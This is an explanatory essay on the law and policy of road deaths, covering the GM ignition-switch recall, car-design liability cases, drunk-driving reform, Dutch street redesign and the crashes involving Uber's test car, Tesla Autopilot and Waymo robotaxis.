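A House committee's majority concluded that NHTSA should have found the defect seven years before General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars, according to PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says* (2014). Republicans wrote the committee's report about an agency under a Democratic president, but the criticisms are specific and rest largely on documents that NHTSA already had. General Motors, which admitted in 2015 that it had concealed the defect from NHTSA, was more to blame than the regulator.

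The Meltons' lawyer hired an engineer who compared the switch from her car with a newer one. He found that General Motors had changed the part without changing its part number, which made the defect much harder for outsiders to trace. The company settled with the family in September 2013 and began the recall the following February. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid about $595 million. General Motors also paid $900 million in a 2015 agreement that let it avoid a criminal trial. The company dismissed 15 employees, but prosecutors charged no individuals.

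In 2004, Candice Anderson lost control of her Saturn Ion, another General Motors car with the faulty switch, in Texas, and her passenger died. Prosecutors charged Anderson, and she pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide. A judge cleared her in 2014, after General Motors acknowledged that the switch was involved.

Engstrom uses the Melton case to argue that private lawsuits bring out information that regulators need, and the case is strong evidence that they sometimes do. The family had a reason to keep looking after the agency had stopped, and their lawyer could force General Motors to hand over documents and its engineers to testify under oath. But the trooper had noticed the crucial connection without any lawsuit, three years before Melton died, and a better-run agency could have acted on it.

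The case is also famous because the lawsuit succeeded, and nobody can count the defects that both regulators and plaintiffs have missed. Jain reports that nine out of ten people with a valid product liability claim never sue. Those who do may settle on terms that keep their findings private. Lawsuits are therefore a useful check on regulators but would not replace them well.

### When a federal standard blocks a lawsuit

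In *Larsen*, General Motors argued that safety standards should come from the 1966 act, not from juries. The Eighth Circuit pointed to a clause under which compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law." On that reading, federal standards were a minimum, and a jury could still find a car that met them unreasonably dangerous.

The US Supreme Court narrowed car makers' liability for design in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000). Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she claimed that Honda was negligent in leaving one out. The federal standard for that year required makers to put airbags or other automatic restraints, such as self-fastening belts, in only some of their cars. The justices ruled five to four that she could not sue.

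The majority relied on preemption, the principle that federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Federal officials had chosen to introduce automatic restraints gradually and let makers try several kinds. If a state jury could hold Honda liable for selling a car without an airbag, makers would in effect have had to install airbags in every car at once, which would have defeated the plan. Under the clause that had helped Larsen, complying with a federal standard was not a defense by itself, but the clause did not protect a lawsuit that conflicted with the standard's purpose.

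*Geier* does not protect every car that meets federal standards. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Supreme Court allowed a family to sue over a rear seat with only a lap belt, even though the federal standard let makers install either that or a lap-and-shoulder belt. Regulators had allowed the choice mostly because of cost, and preserving it was not an important aim of the standard. Courts therefore have to determine why regulators gave makers a choice, which can be hard years later.

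Supporters of preemption argue that a national regulator can weigh costs and risks across all cars, while a jury sees one badly injured person. Opponents argue that standards become outdated, so an approach that was sensible in 1984 may protect a maker long after better technology has become cheap. They also object that the injured person loses the chance to find out what the maker knew.

### People outside the car

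Nearly all of these changes protected people inside cars. In 1963 a federal court in Texas heard the case of a child who had ridden a bicycle into the sharp tail fins of a parked 1957 Dodge. It ruled that Chrysler had no duty to design a car that would be safe in such a collision. The law also still treated a car's speed as the driver's responsibility, more than forty years after the Cincinnati vote on speed governors. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation*, decided by the Seventh Circuit in 1967, the victim of a "wantonly negligent driver" whose insurer had already paid tried to hold the company responsible for building and advertising powerful cars. The judges held that General Motors had no duty to hide that power from customers who might misuse it, and left safety standards to legislators.

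In *Larsen*, a case about a driver, the court said the duty of careful design might "perhaps" extend to other people injured through a product's use. Jain found in 2004 that bystanders still could not hold car makers responsible for designs that made their injuries worse.

Regulators did little more for people outside the car. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology saved 613,501 people from 1960 to 2012, of whom only 2,935 were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. They survived because better brakes or stability control kept a car from hitting them. None of the technologies in the estimate was meant to make the front of a car less deadly. Jain reports that 6,700 pedestrians and cyclists died in 2000 alone.

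In *Regulating the Pedestrian Safety Crisis*, Shill traces the neglect of pedestrians to NHTSA's origins in Nader's consumer movement. Pedestrians are not the consumers of cars, so the agency has treated their safety as almost outside its mission, even though its statute requires it to protect "the public." The market does not correct this, because buyers like large vehicles and makers earn more on them, while the pedestrian hit by a tall hood has no say in the sale. American pedestrian deaths rose by more than 46% in the 2010s. Shill thinks larger vehicles were an important cause, though one of many.

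Some of this harm was technically hard to prevent, since a two-ton car will injure a person at most speeds whatever its shape. But European regulators had adopted standards for the fronts of cars by the time Jain wrote, so a lack of engineering knowledge cannot explain why the United States had none. NHTSA proposed its first standard to protect pedestrians' heads from car hoods in September 2024, 56 years after its first standards to protect the people inside.

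## Two reversals: American drunk driving and Dutch road deaths

Federal standards made American cars safer for the people inside them, but did not change how Americans judged drivers who killed someone. From about 1980, Americans did change their minds about drunk drivers. The Dutch had begun a broader change in the early 1970s, when parents protested against the number of children dying in traffic and towns started rebuilding streets to slow cars.

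### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

Drunk driving was already a crime in every state in 1980, but police and courts often treated it as a minor one. That May, a drunk driver in Fair Oaks, California, killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner as she walked along a road. He had earlier drunk-driving convictions and was free on bail after another crash. Her mother, Candace Lightner, founded Mothers Against Drunk Drivers (MADD) after learning that he would probably spend little time in prison. The group became Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1984. A smaller group, Remove Intoxicated Drivers, had started in New York State in 1978.

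MADD's local chapters brought bereaved parents to legislative hearings and sent volunteers to watch how judges sentenced drunk drivers. Its members objected to calling drunk-driving crashes "accidents" because the driver had chosen to drink and then drive.

The new laws made convictions depend less on a jury's sympathy. States made it an offense to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood, so prosecutors no longer had to persuade jurors that the driver had seemed drunk. Many states also let officials suspend a license soon after a failed breath test, before any trial. Congress pushed reluctant states by threatening to withhold highway money. A 1984 act used this threat to raise the drinking age to 21, and every state had complied by 1988. A similar law in 2000 set the blood alcohol limit at 0.08%, which all states had adopted by 2004. Utah has since lowered its limit to 0.05%.

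In *People v. Watson* (1981), the California Supreme Court also allowed prosecutors to bring a much graver charge, second-degree murder, against a drunk driver who had known the danger, driven anyway and killed someone. California courts now warn people convicted of drunk driving about that danger, which makes their knowledge easier to prove if they later kill someone while driving drunk.

### How much the laws achieved

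NHTSA counts a death as alcohol-related if any driver in the crash had a blood alcohol concentration over 0.08%, whether or not the alcohol caused the crash. The table compares NHTSA's estimates for 1982 with those in its *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026).

| Road deaths in the United States | 1982 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crashes with a driver over 0.08% | 21,113 | 11,904 | −44% |
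| In all other crashes | 22,832 | 27,350 | +20% |
| Over 0.08%, per 100 million miles driven | 1.32 | 0.36 | −73% |
| All other, per 100 million miles driven | 1.43 | 0.83 | −42% |

Safer cars and better emergency care should have reduced both kinds of death, so they cannot explain why alcohol-related deaths fell so much further. They probably helped drunk drivers less than sober ones, because drunk drivers are less likely to wear seat belts. Among impaired drivers of cars and light trucks who died in 2024 and whose belt use was known, 64% were not wearing a seat belt.

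Part of the extra fall had causes other than the law. Americans drank about a fifth less per person in the mid-1990s than in the early 1980s, and as the population aged, a smaller share of drivers were at the ages when people most often drive drunk.

States adopted their laws in different years, so economists have tried to isolate the effect by comparing states that had just passed a law with states that had not. Their results conflict. Christopher Ruhm's *Alcohol Policies and Highway Vehicle Fatalities* (1996), which tried to allow for local campaigning, other safety laws and the state of the economy, found that most of the drunk-driving laws had little or no effect on deaths, but that higher beer taxes reduced them. Thomas Dee's *Does Setting Limits Save Lives?* (2001) used more years of data and estimated that a nationwide 0.08% limit would prevent at least 1,200 deaths a year, about 13%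 of the fall shown in the table. Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum's *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* (2009) found that any benefit from a higher drinking age came from states that had raised it before Congress pressed them to, and that even in those states the benefit did not last much beyond the first year.

The drinking-age result may mean that the law worked best where people already wanted it. H. Laurence Ross, who had earlier studied insurance adjusters, found a related pattern in police crackdowns on drunk driving. After Britain introduced roadside breath tests in 1967, casualties dropped sharply during the hours when people drink, then gradually rose again as drivers realized that the police would probably not stop them. The American decline lasted for decades, so changed attitudes probably contributed a good deal, along with fear of punishment. MADD worked on both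 at once, which makes its own contribution very hard to measure.

The deaths that made the campaign famous were also not typical. Of the 11,904 people who died in drunk-driving crashes in 2024, 61% were impaired drivers, 12% were their passengers, and 11% were pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles. Only 6% of the impaired drivers in fatal crashes had a drunk-driving conviction from the previous five years, so harsher treatment of repeat offenders would not have saved most of the victims.

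### The Dutch campaign against child deaths

The Dutch acquired cars late and very quickly. The country had 45 cars per 1,000 people in 1960 and about 200 in 1970, according to Bruno, Dekker and Lemos (2021), in *Mobility protests in the Netherlands of the 1970s*. Many people still cycled, and the number of cyclists who died in traffic rose from 332 in 1950 to 512 in 1970. In 1971 more than 3,000 people died on Dutch roads, 450 of them children, as the BBC's Holligan reports in *Why is cycling so popular in the Netherlands?*

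One of those children was six-year-old Simone Langenhoff. In October 1971, a driver came around a bend too fast and killed her as she cycled to school near Eindhoven. Her father, Vic Langenhoff, was a journalist. After a car injured another of his children, he published an article in the newspaper *De Tijd* in September 1972 that called on parents to form a pressure group. The group took its name, Stop de Kindermoord ("stop the child murder"), from the article.

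Its members held demonstrations on bicycles, occupied places where people had died, and closed streets so that children could play in them. At protests they carried their children's drawings of crashes, according to 99% Invisible's *De Fiets is Niets*. Officials were unusually receptive, and politicians of all parties agreed that fewer children should die. Maartje van Putten, who led the group in its early years, recalled that the transport ministry invited the young parents to help draft legislation, and that members of parliament gave them coffee while 30 children sang outside.

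Stop de Kindermoord accused drivers of murder in its name, but it put little effort into having them punished. In a later pamphlet, written when about 1,500 people a year were dying on the roads, the group explained that it did not regard motorists as monsters. It saw them as humans who would not always do as they were told. Everyone knew it was ridiculous to drive at 50 kilometers (31 miles) an hour down a residential street, the group argued, and people did it anyway. It therefore had little faith in publicity campaigns and wanted streets where nobody could drive faster than walking pace. It recommended speed bumps, reasoning that they must work because everyone cursed them.

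### Rebuilding the streets

In the late 1960s Niek De Boer, a planner for the town of Emmen, had designed the kind of street the parents wanted. In a *woonerf*, cars and people share a residential street, and bends, trees, benches and narrow openings force drivers to go slowly. Delft began trying the design in poorer neighborhoods in 1969, and the national traffic code recognized it in 1976. By 1990 the Netherlands and Germany had more than 3,500 of these streets.

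The idea spread more easily because towns could decide how to lay out local streets, and the minister could extend a 30 km/h (19 mph) speed limit, originally meant for roadworks, to residential areas without asking parliament. In The Hague, activists asked cyclists to report every dangerous or awkward place on their routes and used the answers to write a bicycle plan for the city. Groups elsewhere copied the method. They argued that people who cycled every day knew more about the dangers than the engineers did, as Dekker (2022) describes in *Between Protest and Counter-Expertise*.

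Bruno and colleagues think the protests were critical to these changes. Their evidence includes interviews with ten activists and officials, who may overrate their own importance. They also set out to explain why the Dutch kept cycling, rather than why road deaths fell. Street design can't explain the first drop in road deaths, of more than a quarter between 1972 and 1975, because there were still few woonerven. In those years the Netherlands introduced a blood alcohol limit, general speed limits outside towns, and compulsory seat belts and moped helmets, while the oil crisis of 1973 discouraged driving. The campaign may have made some of these measures easier to pass, but other European countries were adopting similar ones without it.

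### Dutch and American death rates since 1970

Streetsblog USA's *How Children Demanding Play Streets Changed Amsterdam* (2013) puts Dutch road death rates 20% above American ones in the 1970s. However, the two countries started out with almost the same number of road deaths per capita.

| Road deaths per 100,000 people | 1970 | 2000 | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 24.4 | 7.3 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
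| United States | 25.7 | 14.9 | 10.4 | 10.7 |

The Dutch rate fell by 83% over the whole period and the American rate by 58%. If the Dutch rate had fallen only as much as the American one, about 1,800 people would have died on Dutch roads in 2025. The actual number was 759, according to Statistics Netherlands' *More road traffic deaths in 2025*.

Part of that gap reflects the United States' poor record. The American road death rate rose 22.5% between 2013 and 2022, while the median change in 27 other rich countries was a 19.4% fall, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*. Americans also drive much more than the Dutch, which exposes them to more danger regardless of street design.

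### Article 185

Cyclists' organizations abroad often admire the Dutch rule on who pays after a crash. Under article 185 of the Road Traffic Act, if a moving motor vehicle injures a pedestrian or cyclist, its owner or long-term user must pay unless the crash resulted from circumstances beyond the driver's control. To prove this, the driver must show that he was not at fault in any way. A mistake by the victim helps him only if it was so unlikely that he did not reasonably have to allow for it.

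The ministers Peijs and Donner explained in their *Memorie van toelichting* (2005), a memorandum to parliament, that a mechanical failure is no excuse either. The attentive driver whose brake line failed would therefore owe the injured woman compensation under Dutch law.

If the driver cannot prove the defense, the payment depends on the victim's age, according to *Spoorboekje artikel 185 WVW* (2013), a guide from the Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars. Victims aged 14 or over are compensated for at least half of their loss, even if they were mostly to blame. Children under 14 are compensated in full, and the driver cannot use the defense against them. Neither guarantee applies to victims who caused the crash on purpose or through recklessness bordering on intent.

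Suppose the woman with $200,000 in losses had cycled through a red light, and the insurer attributed 70% of the cause to her and 30% to a driver who was going too fast to stop. Dividing the loss by cause would give her $60,000. In the Netherlands she would get at least $100,000, and possibly more because the insurer must also consider the car's weight and speed and how badly she was hurt. A 13-year-old in the same crash would get the full $200,000.

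The rule does not cover people riding in the vehicle, people in other moving vehicles, or collisions with a parked car whose driver has left it. A health insurer that wants its costs back from the motorist cannot rely on the two guarantees.

The argument for the rule is that a cyclist's mistake usually does little damage unless a car is involved. The car's weight and speed turn a small error into a serious injury, so the motorist should bear the extra cost, which his compulsory insurance will cover. The argument against it, which American insurers also made against the Columbia plan, is that careful motorists pay for other people's carelessness. That objection has had some force even in the Netherlands, where the government withdrew an earlier reform bill because critics disliked how it divided liability between motorists and cyclists or pedestrians who were partly at fault.

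Article 185 probably explains very little of the fall in deaths. Officials drafted its forerunner in 1924, so motorists already faced stricter liability throughout the years when deaths were rising. The Dutch Supreme Court added the guarantees for children and adults only between 1990 and 1992, after deaths had already fallen by more than half. These guarantees may have made some drivers more careful, but drivers have little money at stake because their insurers pay. Britain has a lower death rate than the Netherlands, even though it generally still requires an injured pedestrian to prove negligence. The rule's main achievement is that injured people get paid, and that families do not lose compensation because of a child's mistake.

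### Sweden's Vision Zero

In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in traffic. Under it, the people who design and run the road system share responsibility for crashes. Road users still have to follow the rules, but if they don't and people get hurt, the designers have to change the system. On many rural roads, for example, Swedish engineers put a wire barrier down the middle, so that a driver who falls asleep hits the wire instead of an oncoming truck.

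Sweden had about 61 road deaths per million people in 1997. It now has 19, the same as Norway and less than half the European Union average of 43, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *A two-speed Europe on road safety* (2026). Deaths fell across Europe in those years, so Vision Zero cannot be credited with the whole decline. The designers' responsibility is a matter of policy, and it did not give victims a new right to sue the designers.

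*The Safe System Approach and technology* (2024) points out that many American cities have since adopted the name, but some have left out parts of the original approach. In Streetsblog NYC's *Q&A With Peter Norton*, Norton argues that the idea is older than it seems, because American safety campaigners a century ago also counted casualties and aimed for zero, under the slogan "Safety First."

### What the two campaigns had in common

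In both countries, a parent who had lost a child could tell the public exactly what had happened, and an organization kept working after the first newspaper stories. Both organizations called the deaths a wrong, in words hard to reconcile with "accident." They also asked for changes most voters could accept. Americans could obey the new laws without giving up alcohol or cars, because a friend could drive them home. A Dutch town could slow traffic on one street and see whether residents liked it before rebuilding the next.

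This combination does not always work. Norton has also described American street protests of the 1950s and 1960s that looked much like the later Dutch ones. Most of the organizers were women, and a child's injury or death often prompted the protest. The protesters usually wanted a stop sign, a streetlight or a crossing guard, which a city could provide at one corner without changing how it built its other streets. The woonerf, by contrast, was a design that any town could copy. The Dutch protesters also had more allies. In many Dutch cities people still made about 30% of their trips by bicycle, so a large share of voters knew the danger firsthand. A 1972 study had also warned that rebuilding the country for cars would cost billions of dollars.

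### What did not change

Americans became much harsher toward drunk drivers without becoming much harsher toward careless sober ones. The change also had little effect on car design. Courts can order a convicted driver to install an ignition interlock, which keeps the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, but ordinary new cars don't have one. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers, but the agency missed its November 2024 deadline. Alcohol-related traffic deaths rose by 17% between 2019 and 2024, according to MADD's *Drunk Driving Deaths Accounted for 30% of All Traffic Fatalities in 2024*.

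The Dutch campaign lost strength as the roads became safer. Membership of the national Cyclists' Union fell from nearly 20,000 to 13,000 between 1979 and 1988, and Stop de Kindermoord eventually merged with a mainstream safety group that focused on road users' behavior. Later governments promoted cycling but were less willing to restrict cars. The Netherlands is now the only large European country with a higher road death rate than a decade ago, and its rate is close to the European Union average.

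Tolerance of dangerous driving is probably only part of the reason. Deaths rose by 84 in 2025, and the increase in cyclist deaths was entirely among men aged 70 and over. At least 41% of the cyclists who died that year were riding electric bicycles. Between 2021 and 2025, 42% of cyclist deaths followed a collision with a car or van, while 31% followed falls or similar accidents involving no other road user or fixed object.

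## Crashes in which software was driving

Most of the rules described so far assume that a person was driving. Since at least 2016, when a Tesla driver died in Florida with the car's Autopilot system on, American officials and courts have also dealt with deaths that occurred while software was steering. In two of the best-known cases, in Arizona and Florida, someone was in the driver's seat, and much of the argument was about how much blame that person deserved.

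### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was traveling at 39 miles an hour, driven by experimental software that Uber was testing on public roads. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport disasters, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. Even with the gentle braking limits Uber had set, the car could have stopped in roughly 135 feet. But the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and each time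 it changed her classification, it discarded the record of how she had been moving.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two paths above |
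| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to react, but no alarm told her that it had begun. If a collision had become unavoidable by the end of the delay, the software would only slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

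The Volvo came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off during tests because Volvo's radar and its own might interfere with each other. A few months before the crash, Uber stopped sending a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division and rarely reviewed the video of its safety drivers. In the reviews it did between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 drivers breaking its phone rules.

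Uber had apparently never checked Vasquez's video. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a different phone.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board does not assign legal blame, but readers can easily mistake a finding of "probable cause" for it. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that the crash "was not an accident" because it had been predictable and avoidable.

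### Blaming the pedestrian, then the safety driver

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that Uber was probably not at fault. She thought any driver would have struggled to avoid Herzberg, who she said "came from the shadows right into the roadway" (Fortune, 2018). The police soon qualified this, saying they did not determine fault in collisions, according to Jalopnik's *Video Shows Pedestrian In Fatal Uber Crash Stepped In Front*. Two days later they released a video that showed Herzberg already in the middle of the road, which Fortune (2018) found hard to reconcile with the chief's account.

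The police then tested that account. An officer driving the same SUV at the same time of night could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. A car going 45 miles an hour takes almost ten seconds to cover that distance. The officer was driving at only 5 miles an hour and presumably knew where to look, but the test is still strong evidence against the claim that nobody could have seen Herzberg.

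Some developers of self-driving cars also thought that pedestrians should change. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher whose fund invested in driverless startups, said his message to them was "Please be lawful and please be considerate." Streetsblog California's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame "Jaywalkers"* (2018) compared this with the car industry's campaign against jaywalking a century earlier. The comparison has some merit, since asking people to walk predictably is easier than writing software that can cope when they don't. An early NTSB document said that Uber's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians at all, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The final report was milder, explaining that the software could predict that someone would cross mid-block, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

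The county where Herzberg died had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to a neighboring county to avoid a conflict of interest, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) explains. In March 2019 that county's attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, and she asked the police for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

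Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer told the judge that with only one person in the car, a crash had been bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job had been to keep her eyes on the road. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

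Several of the five signs of normalization were therefore present in Tempe. Officials blamed the victim and then the user, and the company faced no criminal charge. But Uber did change its design. It put a second person back in each car, turned Volvo's emergency braking back on and rewrote the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. Arizona's governor also barred Uber from testing in the state, a far stronger response than a death caused by an ordinary driver would have brought. The city tore up a decorative brick path on the median that had looked like a walkway, replaced it with rocks and added more signs telling pedestrians not to cross.

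### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people sometimes protect a technology's reputation in a similar way. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had only limited control over it. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, the press blamed human error, although the control room had no gauge that directly showed the cooling water level.

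Elish, writing before the final NTSB report, used Tempe as another example, and it fits in many ways. Uber gave Vasquez a task that people do badly. Anyone who watches a machine work well for long enough stops paying close attention, and Landsberg called humans "notoriously poor monitors." Uber then removed the colleague who might have kept her alert and did not check whether she was watching.

Vasquez was partly a scapegoat, but she also deserved some blame, however badly Uber had behaved. She broke a rule that existed to prevent this kind of death, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive person in her seat would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The injustice is that hers was the only criminal case. A prosecutor could have accepted everything the state said about her and still asked who at Uber had decided that one unsupervised person was enough.

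Her probation was also not lenient compared with the penalties for ordinary road deaths. In the ten New York cases from 2025 described earlier, prosecutors charged no driver with homicide, and the completed cases ended in fines of $250 or less. The comparison is imperfect because the cases come from different states and few of the New York drivers were watching television, but it suggests that prosecutors were not more lenient toward the human when software was driving.

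Elish thinks people are most likely to become moral crumple zones just after a well-publicized disaster, before investigators have finished. In the case of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, headlines blamed the computer rather than its operators. The operators could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and the press heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiries had traced them to the software. In an earlier paper, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Tim Hwang found that throughout the history of autopilot and cruise control, attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the work.

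### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida jury divided the blame differently. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but Tesla tells drivers to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

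Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways but let drivers use it anywhere, and that the name led drivers to trust it too much. Their lawyer told jurors that the word "Autopilot" alone showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla blamed McGee, who had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

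In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down what Tesla has to pay.

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

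The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's third of a total loss that the jury put at about $129 million. Even without punitive damages, which are added to punish a defendant and deter others, Tesla's share is more than 400 times the $100,000 that a typical middle-class driver's policy would pay.

Earlier Autopilot suits had gone much better for Tesla. In 2023 it won two jury trials in California, one over a car that swerved into a curb and the other over a crash that killed the driver, Micah Lee. In 2024, just before trial, it settled for a confidential amount with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died when his Tesla hit a highway barrier.

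One difference may be that the people injured in those cases were inside the Tesla, so jurors could think that they or their driver had taken a risk by choosing to use the system. Benavides and Angulo had made no such choice. They were also outside the car, and product liability had long neglected such victims. But three trials are too few to establish why juries decide as they do, and the facts of each crash were different.

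Electrek (2026), an electric-car news site, reports that Tesla had turned down a chance to settle the case for $60 million and that dozens of similar suits are under way. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court based that limit only on the compensation Tesla itself owes, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August.

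Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But two parties can both deserve punishment even if one is more responsible for the crash. The group's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, matters more. It depends on what the company knew about how drivers used Autopilot, and Bloom thought the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

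### Britain's two acts

Benavides's family waited more than six years for a verdict and still has no final judgment. Britain has tried to spare victims such a wait through the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

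Suppose a self-driving car hits the woman in the crosswalk from the first section and causes her $200,000 loss. She has to show that the car was driving itself and caused the accident, but not that its software was faulty or that anyone was negligent. If she was careless, she may receive less. The insurer has engineers, lawyers and other claims involving the same model, so it is much better placed than she is to sue the manufacturer. But it may decide that suing would cost more than it could recover, and raise premiums instead. She would still be paid, but the manufacturer would face little pressure to improve the car.

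The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorized car drives itself, so they could not be convicted of speeding or dangerous driving if the software was driving. They still have to be fit to drive, and they lose the protection if the car asks them to take over and they do not do so in time. For each authorized type of car, a company has to answer to the government for how the car drives. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorization. Withholding safety information from regulators is a crime, and a more serious one if someone dies.

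The act would therefore remove one kind of moral crumple zone, but it would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. Both would still count as drivers in Britain, since Vasquez was supervising a test and McGee was using a driver-assistance system. The act's marketing rules are more relevant to McGee's case. They restrict the terms companies can use to sell cars as self-driving, and take effect on January 7, 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

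Most of the 2024 act is not yet in force. Ministers first hoped to have self-driving cars on the roads by 2026, but Auto Express reported a year after the act passed that the date had slipped to the second half of 2027. The law firm CMS says authorization of cars should begin then. The government has been consulting on safety principles meant to make the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That standard is higher than average driving, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

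One part of the act came into force early, in May 2026, and lets companies apply for permits to run driverless taxis and buses. London's first robotaxi service did not use these permits. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that its cars, which run on software from the British company Wayve and take bookings through Uber, operate under ordinary private hire licenses that require a human driver. No serious crash has yet tested Britain's rules, though they may work well.

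### Waymo's safety record

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. According to Elish, Google gave up on designs that require a person to take over at difficult moments, because it did not think it could make the handover work. Waymo's taxis have nobody in the driver's seat, so after a crash there is no safety driver to blame. The taxis now give more than half a million rides a week in American cities.

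Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

Waymo has to estimate the crash rate for human drivers. It takes police crash records from the areas where it operates, adjusts them because people do not report every crash, and weights them toward the places where its cars drive most. Each adjustment requires some judgment from Waymo's own researchers, and the company has an interest in the answer, as the car industry did when it compiled accident statistics in 1924. But Waymo publishes its crash data and much of its method, so outsiders can check the result.

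Waymo would still have far fewer crashes than human drivers if the comparison left out drunk drivers, who some critics say make the human average too easy a standard. About 30% of American road deaths in 2024 involved a driver over the alcohol limit. If 30 of the 100 human crashes were removed for that reason, Waymo's 18 would still be 74% fewer than the remaining 70. Alcohol probably plays a smaller part in injury crashes than in fatal ones, so the real effect should be smaller still.

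The more serious limitation is the lack of data on deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that robotaxis have not driven far enough for anyone to know whether they kill fewer people. At the national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect human drivers to have fewer than three deaths in 270 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly would have about a 6% chance of covering that distance without a death. Waymo's injury record is good evidence that its cars are safer overall, but it cannot yet show how much they reduce deaths.

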